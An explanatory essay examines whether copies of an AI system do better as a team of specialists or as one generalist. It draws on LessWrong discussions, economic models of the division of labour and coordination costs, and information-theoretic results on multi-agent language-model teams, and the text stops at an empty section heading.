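# Division of labour among copies of an AI: do specialised teams outperform a single generalist?

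## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Division of labour among copies of an AI means running several instances of the same AI system and giving each one a different part of a job, or a different field to learn. The idea comes from human work, where people specialise because nobody lives long enough to master every trade, and firms and universities combine what their members know. An AI system, by contrast, can be duplicated by its operator, and each copy starts with everything the original had learned. Some writers think the copies should still specialise as people do. Others think a single system that learned all the fields would do better work than the team, because all its knowledge would be in one place.

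### An argument about copies of von Neumann

Both views appear in a short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI. The thread began with a different question, whether each further investment in intelligence will bring smaller returns than the last. One participant, apparently Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher in Boston with a particular focus on brain algorithms, thought the answer made little practical difference. If engineers could run brain-like algorithms on a chip, he wrote, they would get a civilisation of billions of John von Neumanns, able to clone themselves and to think much faster than people. (Von Neumann, who died in 1957, did major work in mathematics, physics, economics and computing, and often stands in such arguments for an extremely able mind.)

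His opponent replied that this ignored the cost of running each von Neumann, duplicating him, and retraining him for another task. Groups of people achieve more than individuals because their members specialise, and a group of identical von Neumanns would be of little use until they had retrained. The opponent also expected the first human-level systems to be better than people at some things and worse at others.

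Byrnes addressed each cost in turn. From the amount of computation a brain does and the price of chips, he estimated that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn more or less any intellectual work that people do, would be cheaper than a human employee very shortly after anyone could build it. Copying it means sending a file, which costs a few cents, and the opponent dropped that objection. On retraining, Byrnes pointed out that von Neumann never learned SQL, the language programmers use to query databases, because it was invented after his death, but that he would probably become very good at it quite quickly if he studied it. Byrnes held that the core of intelligence is the ability to work out how to do something unfamiliar, which an AGI would need to invent a technology it doesn't yet understand.

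In the example central to the dispute, a clone of the 25-year-old von Neumann wants to build a chemical factory. He makes a dozen more clones. One spends a few months becoming an expert in chemical engineering, another learns accounting, another learns industrial automation, and then they plan the factory together. So copies can divide labour too. Some of the studying might be unnecessary, since accounting is such a common skill that someone would already be selling a snapshot of an AGI that had learned it.

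After describing this team, he added in brackets that he did not think it was the best arrangement. He expected a single AGI to do a better job if it spent more time learning all those fields, one after another. He also said that he could be wrong, and that it mattered little, because people will assemble teams with varied knowledge if those turn out to work best. The exchange contains no argument for his preference.

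The opponent then restated the case for specialising. Given 1,000 agents of von Neumann's ability, bringing every one up to date in modern mathematics, physics and economics would be a poor use of them. Most should take different subfields, because intellectual diversity and division of labour would bring greater returns. Retraining them would also add to the cost and delay their effect on society. Byrnes called the point about subfields "entirely possible" and said he did not feel strongly either way. He had imagined a delay of "a couple years", which he thought too short to matter much, though a delay of centuries would have made him reconsider. The likely length of the delay is a question for forecasters. The exchange left largely unresolved whether the copies should specialise at all.

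A commenter on another LessWrong post, DragonGod's *Why do people think humans are stupid*, gave a reason to prefer a single generalist. The commenter listed the subjects in which they were competent, such as software engineering and linear algebra, and a much longer list in which they knew basically nothing, from chemistry to law and business strategy. Other people cover most of those gaps. The commenter thought an AI could become good at all these subjects at once and optimise across them, reaching results that experts in the separate fields cannot. *The promise of polymath LLMs* describes how knowledge is lost between human experts. Each field has one version of its knowledge for insiders and another for the public, and people in a second field resist a colleague who uses the insiders' version where the two differ. A single mind that had learned the insiders' version of both fields would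 not lose knowledge this way. It would still have to notice that the two fields bear on each other, and knowing both sets of facts does not guarantee that.

### Weights, context and the ways copies can differ

Von Neumann's clones are a thought experiment. The systems researchers can test today are mostly language models, and we need a few terms to describe what information a "copy" of one has.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. A copy is another running instance of the same model that starts with the same weights. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, such as several thousand sets of company accounts. It changes the weights, so a fine-tuned copy is no longer identical to the others. It can also cause forgetting, which is the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on something new. The retraining cost is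 the time and computation needed to teach a copy a field it does not know.

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens is the usual measure of how much work a model has done. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, any documents it has received and its own work so far. Each copy has its own window, so if one copy reads the safety code for chemical plants, the others have no access to what it read until the text or a summary is added to their windows.

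An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, uses a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, looks at the result and plans again. In many teams one agent is the orchestrator, which splits up the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The coordination cost is the time and tokens used to divide work, pass messages and combine results, plus the errors these steps introduce.

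Two copies on the same team can differ in four ways, and people use the word "specialist" for all of them. They can have different weights, because someone has fine-tuned one on chemistry and the other on accounts. This comes closest to the clones who go away and study for months. They can have the same weights but different contexts, so that one has the plant drawings in its window and the other has the tax rules. They can have different tools, so that a copy with access to a chemical database can look up what another has to guess. Or they can differ only in the role assigned by the prompt, the text of their instructions. In that case, a copy whose prompt calls it an experienced accountant has no knowledge that a copy called a chemical engineer lacks, though the label may change what it pays attention to or how it phrases an answer. A team whose members differ only in role is therefore a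 weak test of the claim that specialists do better, and its failure would be little evidence about copies that had learned different things.

How much specialisation a language model needs is disputed. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for the single generalist more strongly than Byrnes did. It says people collaborate because they cannot fit all knowledge into one head, live long enough to master everything, or transfer their trained neural patterns to others. AI systems face these limits in a much weaker form or not at all, so the economist's picture of specialists who need to trade with each other may not apply. The essay also points out that the leading general models are the best at nearly every individual task, with Go as one exception, and that specialised systems that beat them tend to lose the lead within months.

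Several readers objected that even a very capable model does nothing useful until it has the context of a particular job, and that supplying this context is already a way of specialising it. One of them wrote that the leading models may be the best at nearly everything, but "crucially not simultaneously", because each new task needs its own context, usually unrelated to the others. The essayist replied that "context" can mean either the instruction about which job to do or the experience needed to do it. Any worker, human or machine, needs the instruction, but one model might hold the experience for every job and draw on whichever it needs. The critic then pointed to another kind of context, such as a company's internal documents, confidential information, or the reasoning that another instance has already done. A model does not have these by default, however broad its training was.

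I think that is the right place for the line, though a better way to put it is in terms of the factory.

A language model is trained on a great deal of chemical engineering and accounting before anyone starts a copy of it, so much of the retraining that worried Byrnes's opponent has already happened. That training doesn't include a particular plant's drawings, its supplier's prices or whatever the other copies found out yesterday.

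Passing what one copy has learned to another is harder than copying a file. The essayist suggested that an AI which masters a new field could share the relevant weights. One reader compared this to software, where a programmer can copy functions from another project in seconds but then spend a long time making them fit. Another noted that an operator can paste one copy's context into another's, but the receiving context window eventually fills up. Updating the weights as a model works would avoid this limit, but nobody in the discussion regarded such continual learning as solved, and at large scale it might make the model forget what it had learned earlier. The essayist thought summaries would usually be enough.

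### Four arrangements

The evidence compares four ways of organising the work, and the chemical factory can illustrate each of them.

| Arrangement | Copies at work | What each copy knows | The factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single generalist | One | All the fields | One system learns every field in turn and plans the factory alone |
| Specialist team | Several | Its own field, or its own part of the job | Each copy learns one field, and they plan together |
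| Team of generalists | Several | All the fields | Every copy knows every field, and they share out the planning |
| Merged specialists | Several in training, one afterwards | All the fields, so far as the merger preserves them | Copies study separately, engineers combine their skills in one model, and that model plans the factory |

The number of copies and the breadth of each copy's knowledge are separate choices. An experiment that compares a single generalist with a team of specialists changes both, so if the team wins, its success may come from having more copies. Comparing the specialists with a team of generalists of the same size isolates the effect of specialising, while comparing one generalist with several isolates the effect of numbers.

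In the LessWrong exchange, Byrnes preferred a single generalist to a specialist team. His opponent preferred a specialist team to a team of generalists, made up of a thousand copies that had all studied everything. Both could be right, because they compared the specialist team with different alternatives.

There are reasons to run more than one copy even if specialising brings no benefit. *AGIs as collectives* argues that whoever trains a single AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times to get more useful work out of it, and that copies producing new knowledge would work more efficiently in contact with each other. That contact brings a coordination cost. In human firms this cost grows faster than headcount and eventually limits a firm's size, a limit that Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, expected AGI to loosen. *What fully automated firms will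 look like* goes further and imagines millions of copies that share all their tacit knowledge with its context intact, so that the firm looks from outside like a unified intelligence. If sharing became that complete, a specialist team would hardly differ from a team of generalists. Present-day copies have separate, finite context windows and are far from sharing knowledge so completely.

### What it means to outperform

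A team can outperform a single system in quality, calendar time, or results per unit of computation, and an arrangement that does better on one of these measures may do worse on another.

Quality is the hardest to improve by adding copies. In the thread where Byrnes wrote, one participant proposed that two robots are twice as smart as one. On reflection, the same person said that a second robot with an IQ of 150 doubles the supply of thoughts at that level but does not produce the thoughts of a robot with an IQ of 300. Another participant recalled that Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat a "world team" of many players.

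Teams take less calendar time when the parts of a job can be done in parallel. The clones who study chemistry and accounting at the same time finish learning sooner than one clone who studies them one after the other, even if the lone clone ends up with the better plan.

Comparisons between a team and a single agent are most likely to mislead when the two use different amounts of computation. Suppose one agent plans the factory in ten hours and uses a million tokens, while five copies produce a somewhat better plan in three hours and use four million. The single agent might have matched the better plan if it had also had four million tokens, which it could have used to check its figures or start again. An equal-budget comparison lets the single agent use as much of a stated resource as the whole team. If a buyer splits a fixed budget between two agents, each gets half the tokens, and the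 messages between them use up some of those. The split can at best halve the time, which is worth little to a buyer who is short of money and in no hurry.

A second check is sampling and voting, in which researchers ask one model the same question several times, with no communication between the attempts, and take the most common answer. If a team beats a single attempt but does no better than a vote, its advantage comes from the extra attempts rather than the teamwork. Token budgets count only what the agents read and write during the task, so they leave out the computation used to fine-tune any specialists beforehand.

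## What economics says about specialising when workers can be copied

Economists have mostly explained specialisation by the time it takes to learn a trade, since each new person has to spend months or years on it. The operator of an AI system can train it once and copy the result, which weakens several of the standard reasons for dividing labour. Other reasons, such as the time lost in switching jobs, don't depend on learning, so copying leaves them mostly intact.

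### Why people divide their work

The best-known example of the division of labour is the pin factory that Adam Smith described in *Of The Division of Labor* (1776). Ten men who divided about eighteen operations among themselves made more than 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that the same men, working alone and without training, could not have made twenty each in a day, and perhaps not one. He attributed the difference to the dexterity that comes with practice, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the machines people invent when they focus on a single operation.

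The solitary men in this comparison had no training, so Smith's figures for nails isolate the effect of practice better. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, and one who made them as a sideline could make eight hundred to a thousand. Boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. Making nails full time rather than part time therefore more than doubled a worker's output. But each boy had to acquire the skill himself, whereas every copy of a language model has its skill from the start and doesn't lose it while doing other work.

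Specialising can still save the time lost in switching between jobs. Smith's example was a weaver with a small farm, who has to walk from his loom to his field and then "commonly saunters a little" before he starts work. A copy doesn't have that habit, but it has to read a company's accounts before it can work on them. If it alternates between the accounts and the plant drawings, it must either keep both in its context window or read them again. An operator who keeps one copy on each avoids the rereading, even if both copies are equally good at both jobs.

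Smith argued that specialisation leads to invention, and gave the example of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and who tied a string to it so that he could go and play. A copy that repeats one step all day might find a similar shortcut. If it writes the shortcut as a program, every other copy can run it, so only one copy has to concentrate on the step long enough to find it. Smith also credited some inventions to "philosophers", who could combine "the powers of the most distant and dissimilar objects" because their trade was to observe everything. This favours the generalist, although Smith added that philosophers had divided their own work into branches and got more done as a result.

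This account does not require workers to differ at the outset. Smith thought that a philosopher and a street porter had been much alike until the age of six or eight, and that their occupations then made them different. The objection that identical von Neumanns would need retraining applies equally to Smith's pin-makers. The question is whether the benefits of making the copies different justify the effort.

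Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits specialisation. A full-time nailer in the Scottish Highlands could make 300,000 nails a year but could not have sold even a thousand, so Highland smiths did every kind of ironwork. Copying makes specialising easier in this respect, because an operator can stop a copy when there is no work for it, whereas a human specialist still has to earn a living. Even a very narrow specialist therefore costs little to keep available.

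Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, thought Smith had missed the most important reason to divide labour. If one worker does a whole job, the employer must hire someone who can do the hardest step and pay him the same rate for the easy ones. An employer who splits the job can buy only the skill each step needs. Gans (2025), in *A Model of the Babbage Firm*, notes that Babbage also applied this to mental work, using the example of Gaspard de Prony's French project to compute mathematical tables. One section chose the formulas, seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty others did the additions and subtractions. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

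Copies draw no wages, but a large model costs as much per token when it adds up a column of figures as when it designs a reactor. Suppose a large model costs 10 per unit of work, a small model costs 1, and only a tenth of the work needs the large model. Ten units cost 100 if the large model does everything, and 19 if the small model does the nine easy ones. Babbage's reason for dividing labour therefore still applies, but the small model is not a copy of the large one. The saving is a reason to mix different models and has no bearing on whether copies of one model should study different fields.

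Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, treated learning as a fixed cost. Someone who uses a skill every day gets more from the same study than someone who uses it twice a year, so people benefit from learning few skills and using them heavily. A person can use a skill for only one working life, but all the copies of an AI system can use what it has learned. If three years of study serve a thousand copies, each copy's share is about a day, which is too little to give any of them a reason to specialise.

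Firms also specialise by difficulty. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm in which production workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to specialised problem solvers. Teaching everybody to handle the rare problems would waste a lot of study, but each question passed up takes working time. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) attributes this arrangement to the fact that knowledge can be used repeatedly but the people who hold it have limited time. The arrangement makes sense even when all the workers start out identical.

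An operator who needs more of an expert's time can start another copy of the expert. Better still, the copies doing the production work can have the expert's knowledge themselves, so they don't need to refer problems to an expert. Easier communication instead increases reliance on experts. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg argue that since the late 1980s it has let experts deal with more problems, so the people who work under them need to know less. Copying an AI makes knowledge easier to acquire and probably makes asking for help easier too, and we cannot tell from economic theory alone which change is larger.

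Gans gives another reason to divide mental work. An expert who spends the day answering questions cannot spend it on research, so a firm has to decide which is worth more. Again, the expert is short of time. A second copy of the expert eases that shortage, and the copy can know exactly what the first one knows.

### How large a team should be

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, put the gains from specialising and the costs of coordination into one formula. A product needs a long list of tasks, all of them essential, and a team of n identical workers splits the list evenly. Each worker divides a fixed amount of time between learning the tasks and doing them. The larger the team, the fewer tasks each member has, and the more time there is to learn each one. If the workers' general knowledge is held at 1, net output per member is

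y = A·n^θ − λ·n^β

where A is the general level of productivity, θ is how strongly extra learning time raises a worker's productivity, λ is the level of coordination costs, and β is how steeply those costs rise with the size of the team. The best size is the point at which one more member adds as much to the costs as to the gains:

n* = (θA/βλ)^(1/(β−θ))

With A = 10, θ = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and β = 1.5, the best team has about 33 members. Each produces a net 38.5, against 9.9 for someone who does the whole job alone. At 100 members, coordination uses up all the output. The table holds A and β fixed and varies θ and λ, whose values are only illustrative.

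| Case | θ | λ | Best team size | Net output per member | Output of one worker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 33 | 38.5 | 9.9 |
| Coordination costs half as much | 0.5 | 0.05 | 67 | 54.4 | 9.95 |
| Narrow learning helps much less | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| Narrow learning helps much less, and coordination costs a tenth | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 | 12.6 | 9.99 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to copies. In this formula, the whole benefit of a team comes from learning time, because a worker with fewer tasks can learn each of them better. A copy can start with every task already learned to a specialist's standard, so θ should be close to zero. Becker and Murphy note that if the benefit does not depend on team size and there is any coordination cost, a team of one is best. Very low coordination costs can make a large team best again, as the last row shows,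 but its members then produce only about a quarter more than they would alone, compared with nearly four times as much in the starting case.

A "team of one" in this sense still allows a thousand copies to run, each doing the whole job for a different customer.

The formula is very sensitive to β. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, explained why coordination gets harder as teams grow by counting communication channels. If every member has to talk to every other, a team of n has n(n−1)/2 channels, which is 66 for a team of twelve, 528 for a team of 33 and 2,211 for a team of 67. That is (n−1)/2 channels per member, so if each channel costs the same, the cost per member rises roughly in proportion to team size, and β is about 1 rather than 1.5. Setting β = 1 in the starting case raises the best team size from 33 to 2,500. The formula's team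 size is therefore unreliable without a measurement of how coordination costs grow, which experiments with language-model agents have begun to provide.

Brooks is better known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people add communication channels, and existing members have to stop work to teach them. A copy of an instance that already knows the project needs no teaching. But once the two start doing different work, each has to be told what the other has done. An orchestrator can cut the channels to one per member, but everything then has to pass through its own context window.

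Some of the coordination problems that Becker and Murphy describe may be smaller among copies. They mention members who shirk because they get only a small share of the output, and members who make demands on the others because the job can't be finished without them. Both problems come from conflicting interests, and copies working for the same operator may have fewer of these. But misleading messages and parts that don't fit together can occur in any team.

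People sometimes avoid coordination costs by learning a second field. Economists and lawyers who work on the same questions can coordinate their research, but Becker and Murphy observe that a growing number of people take advanced degrees in both subjects instead. Fewer economists train as doctors, because a medical degree costs much more. The choice depends on whether learning the other field costs less than working with someone who knows it. Once one copy of an AI has learned medicine, the other copies can acquire that knowledge at almost no cost, so by this reasoning nearly all of them should have it.

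In another of their examples, generalists have the advantage for a different reason. Most paediatricians in a city treat more than one disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would otherwise have to visit several specialists in turn. Somebody has to know enough about every field to tell which one a problem belongs to.

### Twelve fields and a chemical factory

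Suppose the factory that Byrnes's clones planned needs expertise in twelve fields, each of which takes three months to learn. If twelve people all learn every field, they spend a total of 432 person-months studying, whereas twelve specialists spend 36. The economic case for specialising is this saving of 396 person-months, and it is very strong when the workers are people.

For an AI system the saving disappears. One system that learns all twelve fields needs 36 months of running time, the same total as twelve copies that learn one field each, and its operator can then copy it to get twelve generalists at almost no cost. Specialising still saves calendar time, because the specialists finish in three months while the single learner takes three years.

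That gap narrows if the system runs faster than a person. At twelve times human speed, the single learner needs three months and the specialists need about a week. At a hundred times, the single learner needs eleven days and the specialists need one. The specialists are still twelve times quicker, but a ten-day difference matters little to someone building a factory. Language models also don't have to learn subjects one at a time. Developers mix chemistry, accounting and other subjects in the same training run and spread the work over thousands of chips.

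The specialists save time, but they have to exchange messages. For example, the choice of a solvent affects the safety equipment, the insurance and perhaps the tax bill. Twelve specialists form 66 pairs, any of which might need to communicate. A single system that has learned all twelve fields can look for such connections without exchanging messages.

An operator can copy a set of twelve specialists as easily as one generalist, so reuse does not favour the generalist. A second factory would need no more study under either arrangement, and spreading the initial study over many factories reduces the amount per factory in both cases.

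The arithmetic also assumes that each field takes three months to learn, whatever else the learner knows. If one of those months goes on groundwork common to all the fields, a single system that starts without it needs 25 months in total, while the specialists still need 36 between them. Forgetting may undo some of that gain. Training experiments are needed to find out whether one model can hold all twelve fields.

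Retraining takes months and also costs money. Suppose teaching a model a field costs a fixed sum F, its copies use that training N times in total, and each use costs r to run. The cost per use is then F/N + r, and copying lowers it by raising N without changing F. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay on specialised AI models, notes that F covers human expertise as well as computation. People who know the field have to decide where a specialised model would help, choose the training data and judge the results. They work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them know how to train a model. AI developers, meanwhile, have concentrated on abilities they can evaluate themselves, above all software. According to the essay, this mismatch has made it easiest to keep enlarging general models. If so, the success of general models is weaker evidence for breadth than it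 looks, because few people have put the same effort into specialised ones.

The formula suggests that retraining is worth it for organic chemistry, where N is so large that F hardly matters. For the building code of one small town, N may be three or four, so pasting the code into a copy's context window each time is cheaper than training.

Identical pupils might lower F a little. Gwern's *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines a world of human clones in which each clan runs its own schools. The teachers have taught thousands of nearly identical children, so they know in advance what their pupils will misunderstand. Clans drift into the occupations that suit them because training and recruitment get cheaper. Software copies have less to gain from this, since one copy can study for all of them.

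Some knowledge cannot be obtained in advance. Becker and Murphy quote the economist Friedrich Hayek on the difficulty of using "knowledge which is not given to anyone in its totality". At the factory, this might include a crack that someone has just found in a tank. Twelve identical generalists, each watching a different part of the site, will know different things within hours, without any retraining. This kind of specialisation persists fully even when workers can be copied, and the copies need messages, or something that functions like prices, to pool what they know.

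There can also be a physical reason to split the work. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization* (2025) argues that specialist teams do better than generalist ones when the surroundings make it hard to do parts of a task at the same time. It tests this in Overcooked-AI, a simple cooking game, with agents that learn by trial and error. Two cooks have little reason to specialise if each can make a whole soup without getting in the other's way, but if they have to queue for one stove, it may be better for one to chop and the other to cook. This is a reason to divide the tasks, not a reason for either cook to know less, since both might be able to do either job. The experiments also showed agents settling into specialist habits as the game grew more complex, even where generalists would in theory have been more efficient, so the fact that trained agents specialise is poor evidence that they should.

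### Hanson's emulated workers

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of copied workers in more detail than most accounts. Its workers are "ems", or brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. In the book, ems reproduce by exact copying, usually as whole teams, and operators delete most of them after a short task. Hanson adds in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that most ems descend from the best few hundred humans and last only a few hours.

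Hanson expects specialisation to persist when workers can be copied. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, a post on his blog, he argues that modern institutions gave up the close cooperation of family clans to gain flexibility and specialisation, and that this has been a huge net win. Copies of one person would have even stronger reasons to cooperate than relatives do, but Hanson expects the firms and cities of ems to avoid relying too heavily on any single clan of copies, because that would lead to nepotism and poor matches between skills and jobs.

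*Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI systems may have little need for specialists. Both views start from cheap copying. Because an operator can use a trained system everywhere, it can afford to train either a very narrow specialist or a very broad generalist.

The two sides differ over what kind of mind the operator copies. An em is a simulated human brain, with human memory and talents. Becker and Murphy expect "limited human capacities" to make it increasingly hard to add to one person's knowledge, and an em would inherit that difficulty. It would also inherit a temperament, so if a brilliant engineer was bad with customers, every copy would be too. Learning time is less of an obstacle. Hanson gives ems a useful career of perhaps a hundred years as they experience it, and learning the factory's twelve fields at three months each would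 take three years.

Hanson's forecast is therefore better evidence about copied people than about copied language models, which already hold far more facts than any person. His worry about relying on one clan still applies to language models, since copies with the same weights will tend to have the same blind spots. Fixing this would require models with different origins, because having copies of the same model study different subjects would only partly help.

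### Objections that apply only to people

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) defend specialised systems against the industry's pursuit of general ones. They argue that the usual objections to specialising lose their force when the specialist is an algorithm or an organisation, but the argument works well for only one of the three objections they discuss.

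One objection to specialisation is that it harms workers. Sociologists of the assembly line described how repeating one small operation all day affects people, and later studies link narrow jobs to boredom and lost motivation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that nobody owes algorithms such protection. If they are right, the objection does not apply to copies of an AI, and it was in any case more about welfare than output.

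The economic objection to specialising is that firms often do better to bring their suppliers in-house than to deal with other specialised firms, because contracts are hard to write, information is poor and every transaction has a cost. These problems don't arise only between firms made up of people. Copies that divide a job face a version of them whenever one has to specify what it needs from another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept the advantage of integration but argue that it harms other people by concentrating market power and spreading failures, as when intruders broke into Microsoft's cloud services in 2023 and put a great many customers at risk at once. They also accept that a system may have good reason to seek generality for its own autonomy and resilience.

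The statistical objection is stronger for machines than for humans. Stein's paradox is a theorem about estimating three or more unrelated quantities from noisy data. It shows that some method that uses all the data together always has a lower expected squared error than estimating each quantity from its own data alone, whatever the true values are. The guarantee applies to the error summed over all the quantities, so the estimate of any particular one may get worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the theorem to explain why models that learn from all sorts of data do so well. They reply that it leaves out the computation required, and that a larger pool of data makes it easier to expose private information and easier for an attacker to slip in false examples. These drawbacks are real, but the theorem holds for any learner, and machines can pool far more data than people can.

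Their definition of "general" also limits what the argument can show about copies. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, so a large company with accountants, engineers and lawyers counts as specialised if it sells one service. By this standard, a single AI that had learned all twelve fields but only planned chemical factories would be a specialist.

One economic argument for specialising is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo illustrated with English cloth and Portuguese wine. Even if Portugal makes both goods with less labour, both countries gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively best. The gain depends on the countries giving up different amounts of one good to make the other. Identical copies all give up the same amount of accounting to do an hour of chemistry, so they have nothing to gain by trading. Comparative advantage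 can explain why a large model should leave simple work to a small one, but not why identical copies should become different in the first place.

Their security argument applies better to copies. Engineers build complex systems from modules with narrow, well-defined jobs, partly to test each module separately and partly to give it only the access it needs. An attacker who takes over one module then gets only that module's access. An operator can limit access in the same way for copies with identical weights. For example, one copy can read e-mail from strangers without access to the bank account, while another pays the invoices without seeing the e-mail. This does not protect the copies from a weakness in their shared weights, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend backup modules with a different design for such cases.

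## Mathematical limits and simulations of specialist and generalist teams

Copies that share a job have to tell each other what they know, and some have to wait while others finish. Information theory limits what their messages can achieve, and a rule from computer engineering limits how much time they can save. In simulations, simple artificial agents do better as specialists on some tasks and as generalists on others.

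### What a message leaves out

Summarising, rewriting or analysing data cannot increase the information it contains about anything else. This is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For example, suppose a sensor log from the chemical factory shows which of four tanks is leaking. Anyone who reads the log can name the tank. A colleague who sees only a note, "the leak is on the east side", where two of the tanks stand, has to guess between them and will be wrong half the time, however long they think about it.

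The theorem measures information as mutual information. If Y is the correct answer and C is a text, the mutual information I(Y;C) is the number of bits by which reading C reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit decides between two equally likely possibilities. If all four tanks are equally likely to leak, the log gives two bits about which one is leaking and the note gives one.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this theorem to compare a single agent with a team. C is everything the single agent has in front of it, including its own earlier reasoning, and M is the set of messages that team members pass to each other. The team makes its messages out of the same material, so M is a function of C, and the theorem gives

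I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

The lowest error rate anyone can achieve from C is never higher than the lowest anyone can achieve from M. A single agent that has C could write the same messages itself and use them as accurately as the best possible reader, and it might also have a better use for C. In the leaking tank example, the lowest error rate is zero from C and one half from M.

The inequality allows a team to tie with a single generalist. A note that named the tank would carry both bits while leaving out nearly all of the log. A team therefore loses nothing if each sender knows what the receiver will need. This is easy with a leak, but harder when a chemist doesn't know that the choice of solvent affects the insurance. A team also loses nothing if its last member reads the full context as well as the messages, but it gains nothing either, because the messages came from that context.

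Tran and Kiela allow for one exception. Language models often use long or cluttered contexts badly and may overlook a fact that is plainly there. The single agent is then in effect working from a damaged version of C, and the theorem guarantees only that the original C is at least as informative as the messages. For example, a model with a 900-page safety file in its window might overlook a clause on page 412, while a copy that had only pages 400 to 450 might find it and pass it on. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team overtook the single agent, but this did not happen when they only added irrelevant sentences.

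One copy can use the same remedy by reading the file fifty pages at a time, taking notes, and then starting again with only the notes in its window. This takes longer than having eighteen copies read at once, but the final reader sees the same notes. The exception is therefore a reason to divide up the reading, and the reason to use several copies for it is speed.

### Copies with the same information

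*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that ideal reasoners who begin with the same information cannot gain anything from discussion that none of them had at the start. In the proof, all the agents receive some shared context, and each may also have private evidence. If all the private evidence together adds nothing about the answer beyond the shared context, neither does the transcript of their discussion, however long they talk. An ideal reader of the context and the transcript will therefore be right no more often than an ideal reader of the context alone.

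The result applies most clearly to twelve identical generalists with the same file, but it also covers copies that differ only in the role their prompts assign.

The word "together" matters in this result, as the paper shows with an example of three independent bits. Imagine three switches, each on or off at random, and an alarm that sounds when an odd number of them are on. Three copies each see a different switch. Knowing one or two of the switches leaves the chance of an alarm at 50%, because a remaining switch can always reverse the result, but knowing all three determines whether the alarm sounds. If an operator checked the copies' evidence one at a time or in pairs, it would look worthless.

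Copies given different inputs can therefore hold far more information together than any one of them holds alone. The example also favours putting all three readings in one context window if they fit, because a single copy with all three needs no discussion.

Agents need different evidence for this kind of gain, but they also have to mention what they know, and the others have to understand and use it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with a small model, all five copies mentioned all of their private clues in only 6% of cases.

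The paper gives two other ways communication might help. An outside check, such as a program that tests the team's code, can reject bad changes. Models that make different mistakes can also correct each other, but copies with identical weights tend to make the same ones. Fine-tuning the copies on different fields might make their mistakes less alike, which would be a benefit of specialising in addition to the extra knowledge.

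Discussion can also make a good team worse. The paper models this with the probability that a round of discussion corrects a wrong answer and the probability that it spoils a right one. If the first is 30% and the second is 10%, gains and losses balance when 75% of the members are right, because 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A team that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, while a team that starts at 85% falls to 81%. An outside check that blocked every change from right to wrong would prevent these losses. The model considerably simplifies discussion by keeping both probabilities fixed however many members agree. In practice, a lone dissenter is probably more likely to give in than one of two dissenters.

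### Why the proofs do not settle the matter

Unlike any real model, an ideal reader immediately works out every consequence of what it has read, without using any computation. Once it has read a hard mathematical problem, a message giving the solution adds nothing.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone else until it is decrypted. In this sense computation can "create usable information", and the data processing inequality fails for readers with limited computing power.

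*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes epiplexity as a measure of the structure that a reader with limited computing power can extract from data. The same data can look random to one reader and structured to another. Classical measures of information wrongly imply that AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level by playing against itself, learned almost nothing, because it received no human games and its rules and learning method are simple to describe. The order of the data can also matter. Language models learn English better from text that runs forwards than from text that runs backwards, although classical theory counts the same total information in either order.

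A message from a copy that has worked on a problem for an hour may therefore help the next copy more than the original file would. But the single agent could also have worked for an extra hour, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does not treat the no-gain proof as evidence that discussion does worse than voting on the same number of tokens. Real models do better with extra computation, whether it is used for discussion, longer reasoning or more independent attempts, and only experiments can show which use is best. Tran and Kiela's proof doesn't include a token budget either, so their claim that single agents do better on equal budgets rests on their measurements.

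The cost of discussion is easier to calculate. Suppose K agents answer a question over T rounds, and after the first round each reads the latest answer from every other agent. Let r be the share of a single attempt's tokens that goes on the answer, with the rest going on the prompt. The discussion then uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent attempts. With five agents, three rounds and prompts as long as the answers (r = 0.5), this comes to 35 attempts. With ten agents it comes to 120. Doubling the team more than triples the bill, which is Brooks's problem of communication channels measured in tokens.

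Both proofs also assume that no new data arrives during the work. If a copy runs a simulation, phones a supplier or measures a crack in a tank, the result was not in any agent's context beforehand, so neither theorem limits its value. A single agent could get the same results with the same tools, so a team's advantage is that several copies can wait for results at the same time.

### How much time a team can save

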